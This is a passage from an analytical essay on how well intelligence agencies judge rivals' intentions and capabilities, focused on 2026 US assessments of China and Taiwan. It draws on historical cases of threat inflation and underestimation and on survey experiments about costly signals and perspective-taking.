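The best public measurement of accuracy is *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), which collected 1,514 forecasts from reports by Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa. The analysts had attached numerical probabilities to the forecasts, so the researchers could compare the probabilities with what happened.

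The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% for an event that happens scores 0.04. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The Canadian analysts scored 0.074, which is very good. Their forecasts explained about 76% of the variation in outcomes. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not.

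The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than the probabilities they gave, and the gap was wider for forecasts that mattered more to policy. Analysts may hedge most when a mistake would attract the most blame. If American analysts do the same, events they call probable may be more likely than the word suggests, but nobody has published a comparable study of American estimates on China.

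The Canadian result is encouraging for questions that events later settle, such as whether a named event will happen within a stated period. A well-informed person could guess the answers to many of the easier ones, since most governments survive the next few months and most borders stay quiet. Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of 284 political experts was much less encouraging. It found that experts often did worse than simple extrapolation from past trends.

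Events rarely show whether a judgment about deep intentions was right. In the 2026 assessment, the agencies wrote that China "aims to dominate its region and challenge Washington's leadership", which is close to the expansionist reading. No event in the coming year could confirm or refute this, since a quiet year would be compatible with patient ambition and a clash at sea with limited aims. Even the statement that Chinese leaders did not "currently" have a plan to invade in 2027 is hard to score. If China does not invade that year, Xi may still have had a plan and dropped it, and if it does, he may have made the plan after March 2026. Good scores on forecasts of coups and elections are therefore weak evidence of how well analysts judge Xi's intentions.

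### From "ready by 2027" to "will invade in 2027"

The 2027 date entered public debate in March 2021, when Admiral Phil Davidson answered a senator's question at a hearing. Davidson, who was about to retire as head of American forces in the Indo-Pacific, said the threat to Taiwan was "manifest during this decade, in fact, in the next six years". Defense News' *How DC became obsessed with a potential 2027 Chinese invasion of Taiwan* (2024) reports that people in Washington began to talk of the "Davidson window", and that members of Congress asked other commanders for their own timelines. Congress later gave the Pentagon authority to send Taiwan $1 billion of weapons a year, and an aide said Davidson's remark had made military financing for the island possible.

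General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said at a later hearing that Davidson had relied on a speech in which Xi told the PLA to move its target date for being able to seize Taiwan from 2035 to 2027. American officials have not released the speech. A congresswoman insisted that other witnesses had forecast an invasion by 2027. Milley replied that they had not, but added that "intent is something that can change quickly".

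In February 2023 William Burns, then director of the CIA, said the United States knew "as a matter of intelligence" that Xi had ordered the PLA to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, but that this did not mean he had decided to invade "in 2027, or any other year". Radio Free Asia's *CIA director* (2023) quoted both statements under a headline about China "readying for Taiwan invasion by 2027". Later that month Burns added that Xi had doubts about whether an invasion would succeed, according to the Washington Examiner's *CIA’s judgment is Xi has ‘doubts’ about success of possible Taiwan invasion* (2023).

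Other officials were less careful. In a memo that leaked less than a week before Burns first spoke, General Mike Minihan wrote that his gut told him the United States would fight China in 2025. The Pentagon responded with a standard line that war was "neither imminent nor inevitable", but people kept calling a senior defence official's office to ask whether China would invade in 2027. According to an American official, Xi complained to Joe Biden in November 2023 about reports of Chinese plans for 2027 or 2035 and said, "There are no such plans."

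Xi Jinping's order for the PLA to be ready by 2027 sets a date by which it should be able to fight, so it bears mostly on when a war becomes possible. When the order is repeated without its caveat, it is easily mistaken for a plan to invade in 2027. Governments set such targets to make their own officials work faster, and China has others for 2035 and 2049. The order is still some evidence of Xi's intentions, because a leader with no interest in using force would be unlikely to give it. *Xi Jinping's Taiwan Dashboard*, an Air University analysis, goes further and lists the order among the reasons why "the balance tilts toward military escalation". The order alone supports a weaker conclusion, since Xi would want a capable army whether he meant to frighten Taiwan into talks or to conquer it.

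In March 2025, Taiwan named 2027 for the first time as a year in which China might invade, according to The Washington Times (2025). The newspaper described this as an echo of American warnings, so Taiwan's statement may not be independent evidence for the date.

That December the Pentagon told Congress that China expects to be able to "fight and win" a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. It listed three goals for the PLA: decisive victory over Taiwan, a counterweight to the United States in nuclear and other strategic weapons, and the power to deter other countries in the region. War on the Rocks called this the clearest account yet of Xi's 2027 goal. The Pentagon's account does not forecast an invasion.

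The March 2026 assessment does not contradict the Pentagon's, because a country can expect to be able to win a war by the end of 2027 without planning to start one that year. The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026) reported that the agencies appeared to have walked back a Pentagon projection that Beijing "wanted to take" the island by force as early as 2027, but the Pentagon had made no such projection. Liang (2026) wrote more accurately in *U.S. Intelligence* that the new judgment contradicted "a widespread interpretation" of what Burns had said.

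Journalists and critics soon exaggerated the new sentence too, this time making it sound more reassuring than it was. The Washington Examiner's *China pursuing nonviolent unification with Taiwan, unlikely to invade in 2027* (2026) turned a statement about present plans into a forecast. James Fanell, a retired naval intelligence officer, attacked the agencies in The Washington Times (2026) for asserting that the party "does not have a plan to take Taiwan", although they had written that the PLA continues to develop plans for taking the island by force if its leaders order it to. Fanell's evidence, that Xi and his predecessor had ordered the PLA to build the necessary forces, is about capability, which the agencies did not dispute.

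### Evidence or politics?

The tone changed between the two documents. In 2025 the Pentagon wrote that China was refining options for unification "by brute force", while three months later the intelligence agencies stressed that Beijing preferred to avoid force. The agencies did not publish their reasons for the change, although under ICD 203 analysts are supposed to explain how a judgment relates to earlier ones.

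A Taiwanese security official told the Taipei Times (2026) that China had probably delayed its timetable because purges over the previous two years had damaged the PLA's command and its ability to coordinate different forces, and because Chinese weapons had performed much worse than their reputation in recent wars abroad. Top commanders, including Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, were under investigation. The official's account is fairly credible because Taiwan's government needs American weapons and public support for defence spending, and so has little motive to play down the danger. The American agencies, however, gave no sign that they had relied on the same facts. On the PLA's ability to seize Taiwan, they repeated a phrase from ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment* (2025), "steady but uneven progress".

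There were political reasons too. Trump was planning a summit in Beijing and had claimed that Xi promised not to attack Taiwan while Trump was president, which Beijing has never confirmed. The 2026 foreword praises Trump's border policy, and Gabbard told senators that the assessment followed the priorities in his National Security Strategy. In May 2025 she had dismissed the acting chair of the National Intelligence Council, weeks after its analysts contradicted the administration about a Venezuelan gang. Her office said she was ending politicisation. Analysts might well have hesitated to write something unwelcome after that. The Week's *What would happen if China invaded Taiwan?* (2026) quotes The Economist, which found the line on 2027 "faintly reassuring" but noted concern about politicised intelligence. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*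 (2026) objected that the agencies had understated China's strategy towards Taiwan.

Burns's remarks are some reason to think the core judgment was honest. He worked for a different president, who had no interest in flattering Trump's diplomacy, and he too warned against treating the order to be ready as a decision to invade. But his remarks support only part of the 2026 finding. He said the order did not show that Xi had decided to invade, while the agencies went further and judged that Chinese leaders had no current plan to invade in 2027. Another sign of honesty is that the agencies kept the harsher sentence about dominating the region, which they would probably have softened if they were writing only to please Trump before a summit. Politics more plausibly affected the emphasis than the finding, though outsiders cannot confirm this without the classified version.

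### What the agencies wrote about China and AI

In the 2026 assessment, the agencies called AI "a defining technology for the 21st century" and China the most capable competitor to the United States. They wrote that China "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030" and is using its talent, data, government money and foreign partnerships to spread AI at home and abroad. They expected Beijing to speed up its efforts to depend less on the United States for semiconductors and AI. They noted that armies had already used AI to influence targeting in recent wars, and warned that humans must keep control of it.

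In 2025 the agencies had already written that China "almost certainly" (at least 95% likely, in their vocabulary) had a national strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030. The 2026 version of this judgment gives no probability. The agencies had also expected the PLA to use large language models to create fake news, imitate people and support attacks on computer networks, but the 2026 section on AI has no such forecast.

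Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) found that AI had become far more prominent since 2024, while election interference, disinformation and autocracies' use of AI had almost vanished from the discussion. It linked the omission to the administration's dismantling of programmes against disinformation. The omission is a clearer sign of political influence than anything in the passage on Taiwan, because the threat had not gone away. The article also wrongly described an extortion campaign that used an AI tool as "China-run". Gabbard's prepared Senate text and her House statement both blamed "cyber actors" and named no country.

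Many governments with China's resources would also want to lead the world in AI by 2030. The agencies' section on AI does not mention AGI or superintelligence, so it does not support the claim that China is racing for either. The agencies also did not judge there what China's leaders would do with a lead, which Amodei's argument for limiting a slowdown depends on.

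## Archival studies of past judgments about rivals

Outsiders cannot yet check the 2026 judgments about China against the private papers of Xi and his colleagues. Historians can study older rivalries more closely because governments have opened many of their files, which show how officials formed their views of a rival and sometimes whether those views were right.

### What leaders notice and what agencies notice

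Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and interviewed former officials, to find out what evidence people used to judge a rival's long-term aims. She chose three cases: Britain's view of Nazi Germany in the 1930s, the Carter administration's view of the Soviet Union from 1977 to 1980, and the second Reagan administration's view of the Soviet Union from 1985 to 1988. In each case she checked whether opinions changed when a particular kind of evidence changed, and what reasons officials gave for their opinions.

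She tested three theses. According to the behaviour thesis, observers judge a rival by costly acts other than building weapons, such as invading a weak neighbour or signing a binding treaty. According to the capabilities thesis, they judge it by growth or cuts in its armed forces. According to her own selective attention thesis, leaders notice evidence that fits their existing beliefs and vivid evidence, such as a face-to-face meeting or a personal betrayal, while intelligence agencies rely on military capabilities because they spend most of their effort counting weapons.

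In Britain, Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, had concluded by mid-1934 from Hitler's writings, other Nazis' speeches and the militarisation of German society that Hitler meant to overturn the order in Eastern Europe. Neville Chamberlain, who became prime minister in 1937, still thought Germany's aims were limited after it remilitarised the Rhineland and absorbed Austria. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, he wrote to his sister that this was a man "who could be relied upon when he had given his word". He changed his mind in March 1939, when Germany invaded the rest of Czechoslovakia. The invasion was a costly act, as the behaviour thesis requires, but it also broke a promise Hitler had made to him personally.

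Carter's advisers disagreed in a similar way. In February 1978 Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, gave Carter a table that sorted Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant. The table left out the Soviet military build-up, although including it would have helped Brzezinski's case for a tougher policy. Carter did not conclude that the Soviet Union was expansionist until it invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. After their summit six months earlier, he had thought that he and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, understood each other, and he took Brezhnev's excuse for the invasion as an insult. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, called the invasion an "aberration" and kept his milder view.

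Ten years later Gorbachev accepted unequal cuts in missiles, began withdrawing from Afghanistan and proposed competitive elections. By mid-1988 Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, believed that Soviet aims had changed, and Reagan gave much of the credit to his private talks with Gorbachev at four summits. Caspar Weinberger, defence secretary until late 1987, never came to believe this, even after leaving office.

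Intelligence agencies judged intentions largely from military forces. In the Carter years, the American agencies that rated Soviet forces highest also expected the most aggressive Soviet policy. In the 1980s they treated Gorbachev's concessions as a tactic to buy time and did not revise their view of his goals until mid-1989. Five days after the Berlin Wall opened, they still warned in a formal estimate of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe. In April 1938 the British Chiefs of Staff judged from the growth of the German army that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. Yarhi-Milo also found that American analysts reasoned in a circle, using assumptions about Soviet intentions to project future Soviet forces and then inferring Soviet intentions from those projections.

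### What three cases can establish

Three cases are enough to disprove the rule that costly signals reliably change minds. Few leaders have given up as much as quickly as Gorbachev did, yet his concessions did not persuade Weinberger, and they persuaded the agencies more than a year after they persuaded Reagan. If a Chinese government made real concessions over AI, some American officials might likewise dismiss them.

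The cases cannot show how often leaders misjudge a rival, or whether leaders or agencies judge rivals more accurately. Yarhi-Milo did not try to establish who was right, and trust in personal impressions misled Chamberlain but served Reagan well. All three cases involve democracies judging dictatorships, because the records of dictatorships are too thin. The cases are therefore little guide to how Xi judges Washington. The British evidence about agencies is also weaker than the American, since the Foreign Office was responsible for political intelligence and the Chiefs of Staff had reason to confine themselves to weapons.

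Her thesis is also hard to refute. It predicts that leaders will believe the evidence they find credible but, as she concedes, it cannot predict when a particular leader will change his mind. Her finding about agencies is more precise and easier to test.

### Counting Soviet missiles

An agency that infers a rival's intentions from its weapons will get the intentions wrong if it miscounts the weapons. American agencies repeatedly made this mistake with the Soviet Union, sometimes counting too many weapons and sometimes too few.

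In the autumn of 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, soon after its first successful test of an intercontinental missile. In December US intelligence agencies estimated that it could have up to 500 such missiles by mid-1961. According to Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, the real figure in 1961 was four. The agencies had few photographs of launch sites and thought overestimating was safer than underestimating. When Soviet testing paused for a long time in 1958 and 1959, the CIA, the Army and the Navy suspected technical problems, while the Air Force thought the missile worked and was already being deployed. The Air Force, which needed funding for its own missiles and bombers, gave by far the highest forecasts. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960, and satellite photographs disproved it the next year.

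Analysts then made the opposite mistake and underestimated the Soviet buildup. In 1964 they forecast that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 700 missiles by mid-1970, but it had 1,371. They had assumed that Soviet leaders would be content with enough missiles to deter an attack. The United States said it wanted only deterrence too, yet it was building more than 1,000 missiles.

These low forecasts helped lead to the Team B exercise of 1976. A board of presidential advisers thought the agencies were too complacent and persuaded George Bush, then director of the CIA, to let outside experts examine the same secret data. Two panels studied technical questions. A third studied Soviet objectives and concluded that Soviet leaders might expect to gain enough military superiority within ten years to challenge vital Western interests directly.

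Ten years later Gorbachev was in power and proposing radical disarmament. Garthoff judges that nearly all of the panel's criticisms of the official estimate were wrong. For example, the panel forecast 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but the real number was 235. It also denied that the civilian economy was constraining Soviet weapons programmes, just after Soviet leaders had slowed the growth of military spending. When the panel found no evidence that the Soviet Union was developing a new way to detect submarines without using sound, it treated the lack of evidence as ominous, which is reasoning that leads to the same conclusion whether or not there is a threat.

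Garthoff is a former CIA analyst writing in a CIA publication, but his figures are specific enough to check. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) is more favorable to Team B, crediting it with exposing mirror-imaging in CIA estimates, the assumption that Soviet leaders thought as Americans did. This is a fair criticism of the forecasts of the 1960s, but Team B's panel on Soviet objectives replaced one unsupported assumption about Soviet aims with another. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) took no position on which side was right about the Soviet Union. It approved of outside review and found the technical panels useful, but concluded that the choice of members for the objectives panel had "predetermined" the outcome.

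Later evidence partly explains why the argument was hard to settle. History News Network describes interviews with former Soviet defence officials, recorded as the Soviet Union was ending, which indicate that Soviet leaders knew a nuclear war would be a catastrophe but still supported preparing to fight one. Team B was right that they were preparing for a nuclear war but wrong to infer that they expected to gain from it.

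Garthoff also faults American analysts for seldom asking how far Soviet forces were a response to American ones. Team B and others called the Soviet build-up unprecedented. The Soviet Union added 1,050 long-range missiles and bombers from 1968 to 1972, but the United States had added 1,060 in the five years before that.

### Iraq and the theory of threat inflation

*Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (Kaufmann 2004), the best-known study of threat inflation, is about the American debate before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. Kaufmann considers a threat inflated if claims about it go beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible, assume the worst on a series of largely unrelated questions, rest on a double standard that favours alarming intelligence, or are circular.

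Bush administration officials made four main claims about Saddam Hussein: that he would try to kill Americans at almost any risk to himself, that he was working with al-Qaeda, that he would soon have nuclear weapons, and that he already had chemical and biological ones. Part of the evidence for the nuclear claim was an Iraqi order for 120,000 aluminium tubes, supposedly for machines that enrich uranium. Analysts at the Energy and State departments had already doubted this because the tubes had a coating that suited rockets and the order was far too large for enrichment. International inspectors spent four months in Iraq before the war and found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. Searches after the invasion found no stockpiles of any of these weapons.

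Kaufmann asks why open debate did not expose the weak claims, although the theory of a "marketplace of ideas" predicts that it will in democracies. Until 2002 Americans had mostly discussed whether the United States could contain Iraq as a regional aggressor, and most experts thought it could. The administration changed the question to whether Hussein would attack Americans at home, and after September 11 few politicians wanted to say that he would not. The White House also controlled the secret intelligence. In October 2002 it published part of an estimate on Iraq's weapons but withheld forty caveats and dissents until July 2003. Journalists mostly reported the claims, and the opposition was divided. Support for an invasion rose from about 50% in August 2002 to 66% in March 2003. A year later, 57% of Americans still believed that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction.

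Kaufmann blames the administration for the errors, not the agencies. His argument is convincing about al-Qaeda and the suppressed dissents, but less so about chemical and biological weapons, because a Senate inquiry found in July 2004 that the agencies had themselves overstated most of the estimate's main judgments. In a review of later work, Kreps reports Robert Jervis's view that most of the error was honest. Hussein had used chemical weapons, tried to build nuclear ones and obstructed inspectors, so almost everyone interpreted ambiguous evidence in the same way. Officials can also sincerely believe in a threat and still hide other people's doubts about it.

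The book Kreps reviewed, a 2009 collection edited by Thrall and Cramer, compares four explanations of threat inflation. Realists argue that uncertainty makes it prudent to prepare for the worst. A second group points to domestic politics, in which presidents, parties and armed services gain from public fear. Psychologists point to mental habits that favour hawkish conclusions. Constructivists study how shared ideas and language, such as "war on terror", make some dangers seem obvious and others invisible.

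The missile gap fits at least three of these explanations, since analysts were short of information, the Air Force had an interest in high numbers, and Sputnik had caused widespread alarm. In a research summary on her University of Oregon page, *Dr. Jane K. Cramer*, Jane Cramer concludes that political players deliberately orchestrated four American panics, in 1950, 1960, 1980 and 2003. Politicians certainly used the missile gap deliberately, but Garthoff's account suggests that much of the analysts' original error was unintentional.

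Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* offers an economic version of the domestic explanation. As the United States grew more powerful, the costs of an ambitious foreign policy were spread thinly over the whole country, while the benefits went to particular groups, which promoted the threats that justified the policy. The same reasoning can explain why governments often react slowly to new dangers, since no organised group yet benefits from pointing them out.

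### The race against a German bomb

The historical case closest to an AI race is the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and refugee physicists in the United States and Britain feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. Their fear was reasonable. Nobody doubted Hitler's intentions, and Germany had first-rate physicists, access to uranium from Czech mines and, after it conquered Norway in 1940, the main source of heavy water, a material useful in reactors.

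In 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war and gave up control of the research. That June the physicist Werner Heisenberg told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that a bomb would take years, and Speer continued to fund modest work on a reactor. In the same months the United States began building its own bomb programme on an industrial scale, and each government knew little about the other's decision.

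By early 1944 British intelligence had concluded that the Germans were doing only small-scale nuclear research. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted proof and sent a scientific intelligence mission called Alsos into Europe behind the advancing armies. In November 1944 its members found the papers of a leading German physicist in Strasbourg. The papers showed that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near making one. Groves kept searching until the spring of 1945, when Allied troops captured Germany's uranium and its leading nuclear scientists.

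Work on the American bomb sped up during these months. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 after he learned that the Germans had given up trying to build a bomb. He later recalled that the colleagues who stayed mostly wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, or hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan. Officials had considered Japan as a target as early as May 1943, partly because they thought the Germans would learn more from a bomb that failed to explode. The project had also cost about $2 billion by the end of the war, and some officials were thinking about the Soviet Union. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test.

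The Americans judged Hitler's aims correctly but overestimated how close his scientists were to an atomic bomb. The weak part of their case was the claim that the rival was racing for the same technology, which is also part of the AI race argument. Acting on that claim was sensible in 1942, because the United States would have been in great danger if it had held back and Germany had been close to a bomb. By the end of 1944 the claim had been disproved, but the programme had acquired other purposes, and secrecy kept most of the people working on it from learning that the original reason no longer applied. A government that starts an AI programme out of fear of China could have the same trouble stopping it. The comparison is imperfect, because the United States was already at war and had an enemy besides Germany.

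### Threats that governments underrated

On 20 September 1949, CIA analysts repeated their view that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953 and could not have one before mid-1950. The Soviet Union had already tested one on 29 August. The analysts had underestimated Soviet uranium supplies and did not know how much Soviet spies, above all the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had passed on from Los Alamos. In August 1950 the CIA instead overestimated the Soviet arsenal, crediting the Soviet Union with 25 bombs that it could use against the United States. Garthoff notes that it had no stockpile of ready weapons at the time.

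The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden for much longer. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling such weapons. Within about two years its leaders had set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, as part of a secret programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat and American officials suspected a weapons plant, but Western governments did not learn how large the programme was until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Because the treaty had no inspections, a government that meant to cheat gave up very little by signing it.

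In 1973 Israeli military intelligence saw the Egyptian and Syrian armies massing. Its chiefs believed that Egypt would not fight until it had the bombers and missiles to strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. They therefore took the Egyptian movements for an exercise and rated the chance of war as low until the day before the attack on 6 October, which began a war that killed more than 2,500 Israelis. Anwar Sadat, the Egyptian president, had decided to fight without those weapons. He wanted to cross the Suez Canal, hold a strip of land on the far side and force negotiations, and did not expect to defeat Israel outright.

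Several European governments made a similar mistake about Russia. From late 2021 the United States and Britain warned that Vladimir Putin was preparing to invade Ukraine, and they backed the warning by publishing an unusual amount of intelligence. The head of the French armed forces later explained that French analysts saw the same troops but thought Russia's losses in a conquest would be far too great. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began on 24 February 2022 and had to leave by road. Ukraine's president had asked Western leaders a month earlier not to spread panic. The Americans were right about Putin's intentions but badly overrated his army, which many of them expected to take Kyiv within days.

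The Israeli and French analysts both reasoned that an attack would not be worth the risk and that the rival's leaders must know it. The second assumption was mirror-imaging, or expecting a rival to see the situation as the analysts did. Sadat wanted something smaller than victory, and Putin expected an easy war. Xi could likewise try something smaller than an invasion of Taiwan, such as a blockade or the capture of a small island.

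### Why famous cases give no error rate

Adding up these cases would not show whether governments usually exaggerate threats or usually miss them, because the totals would mostly reflect which errors people remember. Suppose agencies made 1,000 judgments about rivals, overrating the threat in 50 and underrating it in 100. If historians wrote about half of the overestimates, because leaders had used them to win support for wars or weapons, but only a tenth of the underestimates, readers would learn of 25 overestimates and 10 underestimates. They would think overestimates were more than twice as common as underestimates, when they were half as common. If historians preferred to write about surprise attacks, the bias would be reversed. The 850 judgments that were about right would hardly appear in either history.

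Scholars of threat inflation face a similar problem. Cramer studied four panics, so her cases can show how panics work but not how often warnings are panics. Kreps cautions that generalizing from Iraq alone may lead scholars to expect inflation too often. Kaufmann admits that one case cannot predict the future, but argues that four of his five causes, such as the president's control of intelligence, are built into American politics. These causes are reasons to distrust what a president says about a rival, but they do not show how often the president is wrong.

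The cases are also not independent. The shock of 1949 helped produce the exaggerations of 1950. Analysts embarrassed by the missile gap had reason to be cautious in the 1960s, and their low forecasts later provoked the Team B exercise. In early 2022 some European officials distrusted American warnings about Ukraine because they remembered Iraq. If agencies overcorrect after each mistake, the direction of their next error depends partly on the last one.

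Warnings can also change what happens. In the spring of 1973 Israel partly mobilised its army because an attack seemed near, and no attack came. Egypt may have postponed an attack, or never planned one for that spring. The Israelis treated the episode as an expensive false alarm, which made them slower to mobilise in October. The same uncertainty applies to the Cold War, because the Soviet Union would have stayed out of Western Europe whether it never wanted to invade or NATO deterred it. If China does not attack Taiwan in the next ten years, Americans who wanted more deterrence and Americans who thought the threat inflated will both be able to claim they were right.

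Even a single case can be hard to score. In 2022, France underestimated Russia's intentions, while the United States overestimated Russia's capabilities. A useful error rate would need a complete list of forecasts recorded before the outcomes were known, with intentions and capabilities scored separately. The Canadian study of intelligence forecasts came close to this, but only for ordinary political events.

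## Experiments and surveys on how rivals read each other

Archives show what a few officials believed about a rival, but a historian cannot change one fact and see whether the belief changes. Researchers can come close to this with survey experiments, in which they give people a short story about a crisis, vary one detail at random and compare the answers. The people are usually ordinary citizens and the crisis is usually hypothetical, which limits what the answers can show about governments.

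### Americans and Chinese judging the same confrontations

The security dilemma depends partly on the habit of assuming that a rival knows one's own side means no harm, as Dean Acheson did in 1949. Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek looked for this habit in parallel experiments on Americans and Chinese, published in 2024 using data from 2016. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe 2026), a monograph for the US Army War College, describes the findings. Respondents judged two confrontations, one in the South China Sea and one in Hawaii. In both countries, they attributed defensive motives to their own side and offensive motives to the other. Chinese respondents viewed American intentions far more negatively than Americans viewed Chinese ones.

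This is good evidence that both publics think in the way the spiral model requires, but it does not show whose suspicions are correct. Citizens of a country that was preparing to expand would probably also call its actions defensive, as many Japanese did in the 1930s. The result is about equally likely whether or not China's aims are limited, so it should hardly change anyone's view of those aims.

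The researchers also asked some respondents to think first about how the other side saw the situation. Scholars often recommend this exercise, called perspective-taking, as a remedy for the security dilemma. It made Americans more willing to reciprocate a conciliatory step, but it made Chinese respondents more inclined to escalate when the other side de-escalated. Abbe explains that the Chinese respondents saw de-escalation as a sign of weakness.

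That reaction is understandable, because someone who already believes that Washington wants to hold China down will imagine the same motive when taking Washington's perspective. They would then expect Washington to exploit a Chinese concession. The same pattern appeared in a study in Zhejiang province, which Abbe also reviews. Students who took their partner's perspective sent the partner more money in a cooperative game and less in a competitive one. Jason Pierce and his colleagues, who found that competition made perspective-takers more willing to lie, call perspective-taking a "relational amplifier".

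Other work is more favorable to perspective-taking. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a preprint that reanalyses data from surveys and experiments in both countries, finds that perspective-taking reduced support for escalation. Averages can hide groups that moved in opposite directions, which may explain some of the difference between studies. The preprint's finding that nationalism consistently predicted hawkish views, and more strongly among people who thought the other side hostile, is easier to accept. In *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, researchers asked nearly 5,000 Americans to take the view of China's or India's leader and found mixed effects on support for cooperation. These results suggest that the effect of perspective-taking depends heavily on who does it, and that it can't be relied on to calm a rivalry by itself.

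Abbe reviews a good deal of research in which East Asians adjust to another person's viewpoint more quickly than Westerners do. In one experiment, a "director" told participants to move objects on a grid, some of which the director could not see. About 65% of the American participants asked for clarification or moved the wrong object, but only one Chinese participant did. A similar experiment with British and Taiwanese participants found the same biases in both groups, so the difference may depend on the task. Working out what someone can see is also a different skill from judging what they want. In the 2016 data, Chinese respondents judged American motives more harshly despite any advantage in taking another person's viewpoint.

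The 2016 data are also old. Abbe cites Pew Research Center surveys in which the share of Americans who called China an enemy peaked at 42% in 2024. Opinion has since softened. In 2026, 27% viewed China favourably, up from 14% in 2023, though 71% still viewed it unfavourably. Abbe suspects that Americans might now react to the exercise as the Chinese respondents did. This is plausible, but favourability ratings alone are not enough to show it.

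Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, ran parallel experiments in the two countries in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They reminded respondents of four things that security dilemma theorists say should reduce fear: that people can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, that the two economies depend on each other, that nuclear weapons deter attack, and that each side may be reacting to the other. None of these reminders easily reduced people's sense of threat.

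Bell and Quek see this as support for scholars who think the security dilemma is hard to escape. The evidence is suggestive, but a reminder in a questionnaire is a very mild treatment. Someone who is unmoved by a sentence about trade might still respond to a treaty, or to ten years without a crisis. The experiments show that mentioning reassuring facts has little effect, which is discouraging for officials who hope to calm a rival's public with speeches.

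### How people respond to costly signals

If words do little, a government might try a costly signal. Experiments can test whether its recipients find it believable.

Yarhi-Milo, whose archival work found leaders ignoring such signals, also helped to run one of the best-known experiments on them. In a 2018 study with Jonathan Renshon and Kertzer, she presented an imagined crisis to members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, and to the public. The study covered two kinds of signal. A state can sink costs, for example by paying to mobilise troops, or tie its hands, for example with a public vow that would embarrass its leader if broken. Both kinds made politicians and citizens think the state was more willing to fight. How much politicians believed a signal depended on their general outlook on foreign policy, not on their military or political experience.

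Outlook mattered in both the experiment and the archives, and the two do not really conflict. A signal in a short vignette is hard to miss, whereas Caspar Weinberger had decades of beliefs about the Soviet Union to weigh against Gorbachev's concessions.

*The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srinivasan Rathbun, 2020) reports two survey experiments on Americans that used the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. After a costly signal of Iranian goodwill, the people who changed their minds most were those who had needed the least reassurance. The signal pushed opinions further apart because respondents disagreed about how much it revealed. If China's government accepted costly limits on its AI, Americans who already trusted it somewhat might be impressed, while those who did not would suspect a trick.

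Receivers can also miss signals that senders think are obvious. Quek ran three controlled experiments on sunk costs, described on the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page. Senders who were randomly made more determined were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts, but the receivers did not give way as the senders expected. A government might therefore sink costs to send a signal, assume that its rival has understood it, and read the rival's next move as deliberate defiance.

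Quek later argued that there are four kinds of costly signal. Besides sunk costs and tied hands, a state can commit itself to paying in instalments, as it does when it stations troops abroad, or it can pay a cost that it will recover only if it does what it signalled. In his experiments, all four made signals more credible when the costs were high, and the recoverable kind could work even when the cost was low. For example, a hypothetical government might install equipment for inspecting its data centres that would pay for itself only if it later accepted inspections. In 2023 researchers at Georgetown University, including Helen Toner, then an OpenAI board member, applied Quek's four kinds of signal to AI companies and governments.

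Governments may seldom spend money just to be believed. Dan Altman and Quek reviewed the examples of such sunk costs in the scholarly literature and found almost no clear cases. States usually prefer to spend on things that also improve their chances of winning a war. Outsiders therefore still have trouble reading intentions from military spending, because a new missile brigade may show determination but also adds missiles.

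Most of these experiments measure resolve, meaning how willing a state seems to fight. Reassuring a rival is harder, as Yoder argues, but an experiment by Quek gives some reason for hope. He found that leaders who promise not to fight and then enter a conflict lose support, both for the inconsistency and for wasting the credit the promise had earned, so they have some reason to keep such promises. They would lose less support if they could persuade the public that the other side attacked first, as Xi probably could.

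Threats can also change what the other side's leaders are able to do. In 2015 Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston asked Chinese respondents how they would feel about a leader who made concessions in a territorial crisis. Approval rose if the leader switched to economic sanctions, invoked China's peaceful identity, cited the harm to development or accepted mediation by the United Nations. It fell below the baseline if he backed down under American military threats, especially among nationalists and hawks. American threats could therefore make it harder for Chinese leaders to concede, assuming that public opinion constrains them. During the trade war, an experiment by Quek and John Koo found that Beijing could reduce public disapproval of a concession by presenting it as a win. This effect could disappear if Washington also claimed a win, even when Washington was the one backing down.

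### What survey vignettes can say about officials

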